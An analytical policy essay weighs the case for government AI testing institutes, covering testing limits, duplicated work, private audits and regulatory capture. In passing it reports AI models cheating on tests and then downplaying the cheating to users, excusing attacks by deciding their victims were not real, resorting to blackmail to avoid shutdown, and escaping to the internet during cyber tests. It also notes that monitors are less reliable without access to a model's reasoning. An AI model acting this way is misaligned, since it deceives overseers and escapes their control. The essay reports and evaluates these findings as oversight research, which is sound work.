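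Correcting for this is difficult, because suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 excused its attacks by concluding that its victims were not real. A tester who sees signs of suspicion therefore doesn't know which way to adjust the score. The problem is less serious for tests of safeguards, because working attack instructions are dangerous whether or not the model suspected a test when it wrote them.

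Agents are also difficult to test because the final answer may not show how they reached it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on testing agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists will miss a serious mistake made along the way. Agents also cheat. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples from the UK institute's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In another test, the institute asked for impossibly good results on machine learning tasks. The model's private reasoning often described its methods as cheating, but its summary for the user then played them down or left them out.

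Testers can catch much of this if they can read the model's reasoning. The institute found that automated monitors remained effective when they could read it, but were much less reliable when they saw only the model's actions. But developers decide who sees the reasoning. OpenAI gave the institute full access to it for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the two older models in the comparison, so nobody can be sure how much behavior had changed from the older models.

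Time limits also restrict what tests can find. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behavior appeared only afterward, in monitored use. Long tasks on real networks are hard to imitate in a day. The safety institute's results also changed when it tested a newer version of the same model, so a certificate for the first version would soon have been out of date. This supports Lyons's case against certificates, but the think tank concluded that tests before release were still necessary and that control should depend more on gradual release and continued monitoring.

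The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the tests. When OpenAI blocks a jailbreak that the UK institute reported, outsiders don't know whether a criminal would have used it, or whether one of the private teams working on the same model would have found it a week later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that count doesn't measure how serious they were.

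Developers could answer part of this question with little effort by publishing what share of the institute's reports described problems that their own staff or contractors had already found. The smaller that share, the more the institute would be adding. A small share would also probably mean that there were many more problems nobody had found. No developer is known to have published such a figure.

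Irving gives a reason to expect the overlap to be small. When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about was easier to do inside an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take". He argues that company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of approaches, partly because of what they have access to and partly because of groupthink. He also says he has seen the institute's research shape important government decisions, mostly out of public view. He was in a position to know, but he is also very fond of the institute, and readers cannot check the decisions he has in mind.

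## The argument that others already do the work

Critics who accept that government testers find real flaws can still object that someone else would have found them. Developers test their own models, private evaluators also test them, security agencies watch for cyberattacks and weapons, and Britain and the United States each pay for a testing body. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked "what role does government testing actually play" if companies also build their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. A budget office could ask the same question, though Koepke was complaining about an unclear mission and did not propose closing anything.

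### What a second test adds

Suppose a test misses 30 out of 100 dangerous flaws. If a second test also misses 30%, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will on average catch 21 of the 30 flaws the first test missed, leaving 9 undetected. But if a second team runs the first test again in the same way, it will miss the same 30 flaws.

Most real testers fall in between. Suppose the method everyone uses can't detect 10 of the 100 flaws, and each tester misses another 20 by chance. Each still misses 30, but extra testers now help much less.

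| Number of testers | Flaws all of them miss, if fully independent | Flaws all of them miss, if 10 are invisible to a shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

The critics have a point, because the gains from adding testers fall quickly in both columns. If a government body is the fifth tester of a model, it catches less than one extra flaw in 100, even if it is fully independent. In the right-hand column, no number of similar testers brings the missed flaws below 10, though a single tester with a different method might. A government tester is therefore most useful if it looks for flaws in a way that the others don't, or has no reason to overlook what it finds.

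Testers do share methods. Several national institutes use the UK institute's Inspect toolkit, and many researchers have relied on "scheming evaluations", which place a model in an invented situation to see whether it will secretly misbehave. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that the UK institute criticized many of these tests in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers let models read emails showing that a user planned to shut them down and was having an affair, then closed off the models' other options until some tried blackmail. Researchers defend such tests as a way to learn what a model can do. But if four organizations run tests with the same weakness, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than a single result.

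### Developers' own tests

Lyons, who opposed government vetting, would rely first on developers because they have "reputational and commercial incentives to self-police". Developers and institutes do much of the same technical work. Both measure what a model can do in hacking and biology, and both try to break its safeguards. A developer can also start testing while it is still training the model and run far more tests, as OpenAI did with its huge automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

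Even a careful search by a developer can miss something serious. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cyber tests, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's own staff came across those transcripts in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

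Developers can also get a review that is barely independent. For its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic gave internal messages, documents and code to a copy of Mythos 5, one of the main models the report assessed, and included the model's review of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the report's strangest section. The review could still catch errors, since a model can read far more than a person can, but it is poor evidence about whether Mythos 5 is hiding anything.

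Government testers have some knowledge that developers lack. Weapons scientists may know from classified work which steps in making a nerve agent are hardest, so they can tell whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make one. Governments can't share that knowledge with every AI company. A government can also warn hospitals and water companies about a new method of attack without worrying about lost sales.

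### Private evaluators

Private evaluators are a more serious alternative to the institutes, because they don't sell the models they test. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, as the UK institute did. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in the year METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. The UK institute also attacks companies' internal monitors, so this work is duplicated.

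METR is also well funded. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is seven times what Congress gives the US center each year, although the commitments may cover several years. A critic can fairly ask why taxpayers should pay for this work if donors will.

Whether others already do the work depends on the risk. METR specializes in what AI agents can do on their own and whether they might act against their developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Loss of control is not on the US center's list of main risks, so METR covers a subject that the American government mostly doesn't.

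Testing for weapons knowledge is much harder for a nonprofit, which may need secret information to write the questions and grade the answers. Governments could give private evaluators security clearances, as they do with defense contractors, but officials would still have to supply the secrets and read the results. A private evaluator also generally needs the developer's permission to pass on what it learns about an unreleased model, while the institutes already share their findings with security agencies.

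### Security agencies

The strongest claim of duplication concerns other parts of the same government. Trump's June 2026 order put classified cyber testing under the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other essential services. The order left the Commerce Department with a consultative role, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Some officials complained that the new group would repeat the center's work, but the same overlap could justify closing the center. The NSA in particular knows far more than Commerce about how foreign hackers operate.

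The other two agencies were less well prepared. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury understands threats to banks, but the Brennan Center thought it lacked the expertise to lead on AI risks in general. The Brennan Center is a critic of the administration. It was writing two weeks after Trump signed the order, so it could judge only how prepared the agencies were at the start.

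The order deals with cyber risks, so if the US center closed, it would be unclear who would run its biological and chemical tests. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. These jobs can conflict, and it may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret. A civilian tester has no such motive and can publish what it finds. Analysts thought publication was unlikely to continue under security agencies, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. The center has already lost part of this advantage because the White House restricted its reports.

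Britain has divided the work more clearly, with the UK institute testing models and the National Cyber Security Centre protecting networks. The two have worked together on how defenders can use AI and on how developers should handle reports of broken safeguards.

### Other countries' institutes

Britain and the United States have tried to avoid repeating each other's tests. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Joint testing saves effort, but a joint result is weaker evidence than two separate results that agree, because teams that plan a test together are more likely to miss the same flaws.

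Institutes that work separately can find more flaws. In 2025, the two institutes found different kinds of flaw in ChatGPT Agent. If either government had closed its institute because the other existed, OpenAI might have learned of only one kind.

Each country also has a political reason to keep its own testers. When Britain temporarily lost access to Anthropic's newest model in autumn 2026, its government still had people who could test other leading models. Without them, it would have depended on whatever the United States chose to share. The United States faces less risk of losing access, since most leading developers are American. But it would be odd for it to rely on British tests after asking companies to withhold new models from Britain.

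The duplication argument is stronger against a small country that plans to repeat tests others already run on the same models. It would add more by checking whether safeguards work in its own language, or by joining shared exercises. One such exercise, in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

### Liability in the courts

Lyons would back up the developers' own tests with lawsuits. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to look for dangers before release. Each case would also reveal which abilities and design choices hurt people, and Lyons expects industry standards to develop from the results. He admits this is slower and messier than licensing. But courts can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, which neither institute can do.

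Lawsuits deter too little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A testing program that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year. It would reduce the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so a company that cares only about profit would not pay for it.

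This problem hardly affects ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, because a large developer could pay damages in many such cases. Lawsuits may deter those harms better than the institutes do, since the institutes mostly test for rarer, larger dangers.

Harms from cyberattacks and weapons are harder to litigate. A hospital that sues a developer after a cyberattack may have to prove which model the criminal used, that the attack would have failed without it, and that the developer was careless. If the model came from a foreign company that gives its weights away, the hospital may have nobody it can realistically sue. The fear that test results will help people suing them may also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly. Courts can counter this by treating a failure to test as careless, but they would first need to know what tests a careful developer runs. Public testers can help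 by publishing their methods.

### Insurance

An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has a strong reason to find out how likely they are. It can demand tests before it sells a policy, and charge more to cover a risky model. American car insurers already fund crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier, and this different method revealed faults in many cars that had done well in older tests. But insurers have not replaced government testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs its own crash tests, publishes the results and sets national standards.

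Insurers would find the risks of advanced AI much harder to price. They can learn from millions of past car crashes, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Many losses could also occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals against cyberattacks for $10 million each and expects five claims a year, or $50 million. If all the hospitals use the same AI model, and a flaw in it lets attackers into every one, the claims reach $10 billion.

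Insurers usually cap what they will pay for such losses or exclude them, so coverage may be missing where the public needs it most. A developer can also go without insurance unless a law requires it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to share the largest losses from terrorism with insurers. A government that did the same for AI would carry much of the risk, so it would have good reason to employ its own testers.

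### Private auditing

Private auditing has more evidence behind it than the other substitutes, because AI companies have begun to try it. METR's review of October 2026 shows what an outside evaluator can learn from limited access. Anthropic's August risk report had found a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's wishes. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

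Their best guess was that the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. That makes the conclusion less reassuring, because it will stop holding as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review relied on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Jurkovic and colleagues did not use their own tests or staff interviews, so they had little chance of finding something that the report omitted. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic also had the right to remove parts of the review or block it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

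METR saw much more for its next project. From mid-August to late October, it analyzed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping rival developers, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check how it reached those conclusions.

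Even so, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

In October Anthropic also announced better terms for future work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that six METR staff will have access similar to that of the company's own risk team, except to user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can ask for redactions in a few fixed categories but can no longer block publication. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the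 security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. That is a reasonable worry, but the US center is no better staffed if it has about 30 people for the five developers it works with, since that is also six per developer.

A developer can still dismiss its auditor even if it gives the auditor better access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. METR takes no payment from developers, so they can't threaten its income, but they could end the access to their models that its reviews depend on.

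An auditor that depends on a developer for money has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that can choose its auditor may prefer a lenient one. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Some draft US laws try to solve this problem by having government license and oversee private auditors, but the officials in charge would need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one.

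The institutes' access is also voluntary, so developers can refuse them. But refusing a government is riskier than dismissing METR, because a legislature can make access compulsory. A developer that finds METR too strict can hire another evaluator, but the UK institute will keep reporting to British ministers even if the developer dislikes its findings.

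## The argument that the institutes are captured

Critics argue that the institutes have been captured, even though they run mainly on public money and a developer that dislikes their findings cannot cut their funding. Regulatory capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the interests of a group it deals with instead of the public. Critics disagree about which group has captured the institutes. Some blame the largest developers, others blame the movement that worries about catastrophic AI risk, and others blame the politicians in power. People often combine these accusations, although some of the evidence for one counts against another.

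### Where the idea comes from

The idea of capture belongs to public choice economics, which assumes that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives much as buyers and sellers do. *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought companies wanted to use the government's power to force people to do things, mainly to get subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for their products, and fixed prices. They would often prefer limits on competitors to subsidies, because newcomers would soon take a share of the subsidies. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American air routes, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

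Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, about $25 per person. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake will hire lobbyists.

Stigler had limited evidence for his theory. He found that in the early 1930s states set stricter weight limits on trucks where rail journeys were short and trucks competed best with trains, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note another possible explanation. States with short rail journeys may have been more densely populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered more people there. The theory also fits badly with the United States' deregulation of airlines and trucking within about a decade of its publication.

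*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a higher standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what policy would have served the public, and show that the actual policy moved away from it toward a special interest. Showing that the interest group had a motive is not enough. They should also show that it intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition with industry in mind, but they accept that unions or activists can capture an agency too.

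They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the special interest reduces the regulation's benefits, but the public still gains overall. Only strong capture is a reason to close an institute. An institute that knowingly reassured people about a dangerous model might be strongly captured, but one that left an embarrassing paragraph out of a useful report would not be.

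Neither institute can keep a competitor out of the market, so Stigler's main worry applies only indirectly. An institute could still help a favored company through its publications and its advice to lawmakers. Signs of capture are hard to interpret because each also has an innocent explanation.

| Possible sign of capture | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Softened findings | The developer corrected a mistake | Drafts from before and after the developer commented |
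| Advice that raises rivals' costs | The rule is useful but costs small companies more for their size | Whether the advice spares small companies where that is safe |
| Silence about a favored company | The details would help attackers | Whether the institute publishes similar details about other companies |

The innocent explanation for higher costs is often true. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman later refined Stigler's theory. Peltzman observed that requiring companies to prove new drugs are safe and effective may protect patients, but that large companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but they also drove many smaller banks out of business.

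### Capture by the largest developers

There are good reasons to expect developers to have too much influence over the institutes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI.

Critics on the right and the left both argue that the institutes are captured. On the right, Paul Winfree accused AI companies of trying to choose their own regulator when they lobbied for the US institute in 2024, and Ted Cruz complained that "members of big tech" helped to run it. On the left, Serena Oduro objected in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) to the US center becoming industry's main point of contact in government. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research group that studies the social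 effects of technology. At NIST's first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, she asked that every working group consider civil society's concerns, such as discrimination. NIST did not do this, and a planned group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Her account shows that people outside industry lost influence, but she names no company that asked for the change.

Developers could influence the institutes through staff who move between the two. Geoffrey Irving came to the UK institute from Google DeepMind, and Collin Burns had worked at two developers before the Commerce Department briefly chose him to run the US center. Many of the UK institute's staff have had large job offers from AI companies. A tester who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on its models, but could also impress it by breaking its safeguards, since developers pay people to do that.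 The managers who negotiate access and approve the wording of reports are probably more tempted to be lenient than the testers are.

A subtler risk is cultural capture, in which officials who spend their time with an industry come to see problems as it does, often without noticing. In 2024 the UK institute planned a San Francisco office, partly to recruit Silicon Valley talent, and an office there also brings its staff closer to the people whose work they test. Irving, however, came to think that company safety teams suffer from groupthink. He is only one person, but his example shows that people hired from a developer do not always share its views.

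Temporary appointments carry more risk of capture than permanent moves. Both OpenAI and Michael Kratsios want experts to do "tours of duty" in government. Someone on a two-year tour knows roughly when they will need another job, and an AI developer is a likely employer.

### What goodwill does to candor

Access that depends on a developer's consent can make even an honest institute less candid. Suppose an institute expects to test eight more models from one developer, and thinks a harsh public report would raise the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points. By publishing the report, it would lose 0.8 of a future test on average. A director who cares only about public safety might reasonably leave out a damaging paragraph if including it would do less good than the testing lost. This pressure grows with the number of tests the institute expects to run, so it is strongest with the most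 important developers.

This pressure mostly affects what an institute publishes. In private, a developer usually wants to hear about flaws so that it can fix them, as OpenAI did after the UK institute's reports in 2025. An institute could therefore make models much safer while telling the public less than it should.

The British record shows few signs of such softening. OpenAI reported the institute's successful attacks in its own document for GPT-5.6, and the institute published its embarrassing findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither company is known to have withdrawn access in response. The 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 followed a request from the White House, and no public evidence connects it to a harsh report.

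But outsiders see only the findings an institute chooses to publish. They cannot compare a final report with an earlier draft, or count the reports that nobody wrote because they might have caused trouble. An institute could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the changes each developer requested and saying which it accepted. Neither institute is known to do so routinely.

### OpenAI's campaign for the US center

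In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked Congress to make the US center permanent and give it more money, classified computing and the freedom to pay competitive salaries. The most capable models would have to go through the center's tests before release. But the center could only recommend changes, and if it missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

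Sam Altman went to Washington that week to ask for the money and to argue against requiring government approval of AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) pointed out that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by slowing releases, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The plan shows few of the signs of capture that Stigler would have looked for. Its compulsory tests would apply only to the most capable models, so OpenAI would bear the cost and most start-ups would not. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) noted that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out. Ball also thought that a central AI regulator would face pressure not only from developers but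 also from teachers, lawyers, doctors and other groups whose work AI threatens.

OpenAI's plan looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of acquiring it. They quote an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public's wish for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A developer might want a powerless testing body for the same reason. But Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer expected and doesn't establish how the commission behaved. Likewise, OpenAI's plan is evidence of what the company wants, not of how the center tests its models.

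The override of state laws deserves the most suspicion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan specifies the override in far more detail than how to measure dangers, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. Congress could therefore end the state rules at once in return for tests that nobody had yet designed. Some lawmakers proposed a similar exchange that month in a draft bill that would also have given the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

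In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that federal law should build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that the federal government has experts and secret information that no state can match. He also disclosed that OpenAI was discussing the planned federal testing framework with the administration. The company was therefore helping to shape the rules for its own examination. Officials need developers' technical advice, but the finished framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not check how much of that advice officials had followed.

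By then OpenAI was asking for more demanding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting among the company's requests. OpenAI also endorsed mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that wanted only Olney's kind of supervision would be unlikely to ask for all this, although asking for strict rules carries little risk when Congress has almost no time left to pass them.

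Many people who don't share OpenAI's interests also support the center. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year, FedScoop reported. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for that sum. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the center serves OpenAI.

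Researchers who study industry influence mostly worry about too little regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and the experts' main fear was that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by deciding which issues get attention, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are opinions, not measurements, but if they are right, closing a public source of information about AI models would make the problem worse.

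### Personal and institutional interests

Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK institute, is also an investor who founded the investment firm Plural in 2021 with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the payments company Wise. City AM's *AI Safety Institute* page reports that Hogarth has restructured Plural and moved its headquarters out of Britain. This is awkward for a government that wants technology investors to stay, but the move has no clear bearing on how the institute tests models. It would matter much more if he or Plural held shares in a developer that the institute tests, or in a competitor of that developer, and he took part in decisions that affected the value of those shares. City AM reported no breach of the rules.

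The institute also has partners in the industry. Britain launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research program on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to such ties on principle. When the UK institute changed its name, Khlaaf (2025) said that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She feared that superficial tests would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. The partnership gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but the institute still published the findings about Mythos 5.

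People outside the institutes have conflicts of interest too. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found former policymakers working for major AI companies and public officials owning shares in companies they regulated. The best-known accusation of capture in AI policy came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House, who accused a developer of harming start-ups.

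### Capture by the safety movement

Sacks made the accusation in a post on X on October 14, 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg, 2025). He also held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). The accusation concerned a company and state laws and did not mention either institute, so it is weak evidence that Sacks thought the institutes were captured.

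His supporters can point to Anthropic's political activity. The company had backed state regulation of AI, and by April 2026 it had given $20 million to a political committee that supports restrictions, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. This shows that Anthropic acted to change policy, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture. It does not show that the policies were bad for the public, or that the company supported them to hurt competitors.

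The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected it, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The company and its friends could be expected to reply this way, so OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. Within a year, OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, was recommending the laws of three states as a model for Congress, which it would hardly have done if their main effect were to give Anthropic an advantage. The laws could still favor both companies at the expense of smaller ones.

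The safety movement could influence an institute more directly by supplying its staff. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in early 2025 that most of the US institute's staff came from the group worried about catastrophic risk, not the separate group that studies bias and misinformation. Many people in Washington mistakenly thought the institute was making AI "woke" or censoring it. Ball knew of no institute document that fit this description. He thought the complaint applied better to NIST, because its general guidance on AI risk covered bias, misinformation and the environment.

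The institute's political opponents had therefore blamed it for another group's concerns. Its staff may still have been biased in their own way. People who think floods are likely are more inclined to become flood engineers, and this isn't usually called capture. It would become a problem if the engineers exaggerated the danger or ignored results that disappointed them.

The UK institute has a fairly good record on this point. In 2025 it criticized the methods behind the movement's own research on scheming. It also published the alarming results of its Mythos Preview test along with the test's limits, which an institute that wanted to frighten people could easily have left out.

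Bias in the choice of subjects is harder to detect, because no single report would show what a like-minded staff had never thought to test. Ball thought the safety community concentrated too much on certain risks. But politicians also helped narrow the list of subjects when they renamed the two institutes.

### What resignations show

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter, thezvi, offered another reply in autumn 2026 to people who describe AI warnings as marketing or regulatory capture. He argued that AI companies discourage worried employees from speaking, mostly through social pressure but sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. Some employees then resign so they can talk. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let them talk while they still worked there. His examples included Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing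 chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought progress was already too fast.

Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone means what they say. If sincere employees are three times as likely to resign this way as employees helping with a marketing plan, a reader who began at even odds should move to three to one in favor of sincerity. The figure of three is only an illustration, but it would be hard to argue that sincere employees are less likely to resign. Many of those who resigned also want AI development to slow down, which would cost their former employers money.

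But a company can be self-interested even if its employees are sincere. Anthropic's managers could share their staff's fears and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic, so capture does not require anyone to lie. A company might also want the public to fear AI in general while keeping its employees quiet about its own products. O'Callahan's resignation from Google is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz's reply is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are marketing, but it only weakens the claim that developers use them to seek favorable rules. Sincere warnings can also be wrong, and testers are needed to find out whether these are.

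### Capture by the government of the day

Civil liberties groups worry more about the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan experts to carry out policy.

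A political superior can dismiss an institute's head, hold back a report or make clear which subjects are unwelcome. After a few such decisions, staff know what causes trouble and may avoid it without being told to. Burns's removal and the center's informal ties to the White House could have this effect even if no official changed a sentence in a report.

Political control, however, is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if officials act for a special interest. Voters elect governments to direct agencies, and an official who delays a report because it might help attackers is trying to serve the public, perhaps mistakenly. Critics of the center's ties to the White House fear that officials will act for the technology industry instead.

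Some of the administration's choices give them reason to worry. Trump first put two venture capitalists, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy. Both left those posts in 2026, but Sacks still sits on the president's technology advisory council. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would check whether they did it.

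The administration made other choices that a government captured by AI developers in general would be unlikely to make. It restricted Anthropic's exports, fought the company over military use of its models and reportedly dropped Burns because he had worked there. These choices would be consistent with favoritism toward Anthropic's competitors, but no one has shown that a competitor asked for them.

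The strongest public evidence of capture is that the US center has resumed publishing reports on Chinese models but not its dedicated reports on American ones. This spares American developers, including Anthropic and its rivals, a kind of scrutiny that Chinese developers still get, but it doesn't favor one American company over another. No evidence has emerged that the developers asked for this. Nor has anyone identified a case in which officials softened a finding, or in which either institute wrote a rule that raised a competitor's costs.

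Toh complained that officials were failing to clarify the government's role in testing, and said they should explain such consequential decisions in public. He does not want less government testing. The White House can silence the center's staff, but closing the center would leave the public knowing even less.

Britain's institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, but still publishes findings that embarrass developers. Most of those developers are American, so British ministers have less reason to protect them. The institute's independence would face a harder test if it found a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for the health service.

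## The argument that voluntary tests become licensing

Licensing means that a company may not release a product without the government's permission. Neither institute has that power, and most critics want to keep it that way. Some fear that officials could get it without a vote in Congress, because a company that routinely shows its models to the government may one day find it can't realistically refuse. Events in the United States between May and August 2026 came close to this prediction. But the offices that held models back were separate from the one that tested them, so closing the testing body might not prevent a repeat.

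### From an offer to a permission

In the path critics fear, officials first offer to test a model, and the developer is free to decline. Declining then becomes risky, perhaps because officials can hurt the company in other ways. Once the leading developers all take part, officials begin to ask for changes or a later launch, and the companies agree because refusing would hurt them. A developer then needs official approval in practice, although Congress never required it and the developer has no formal decision to appeal.

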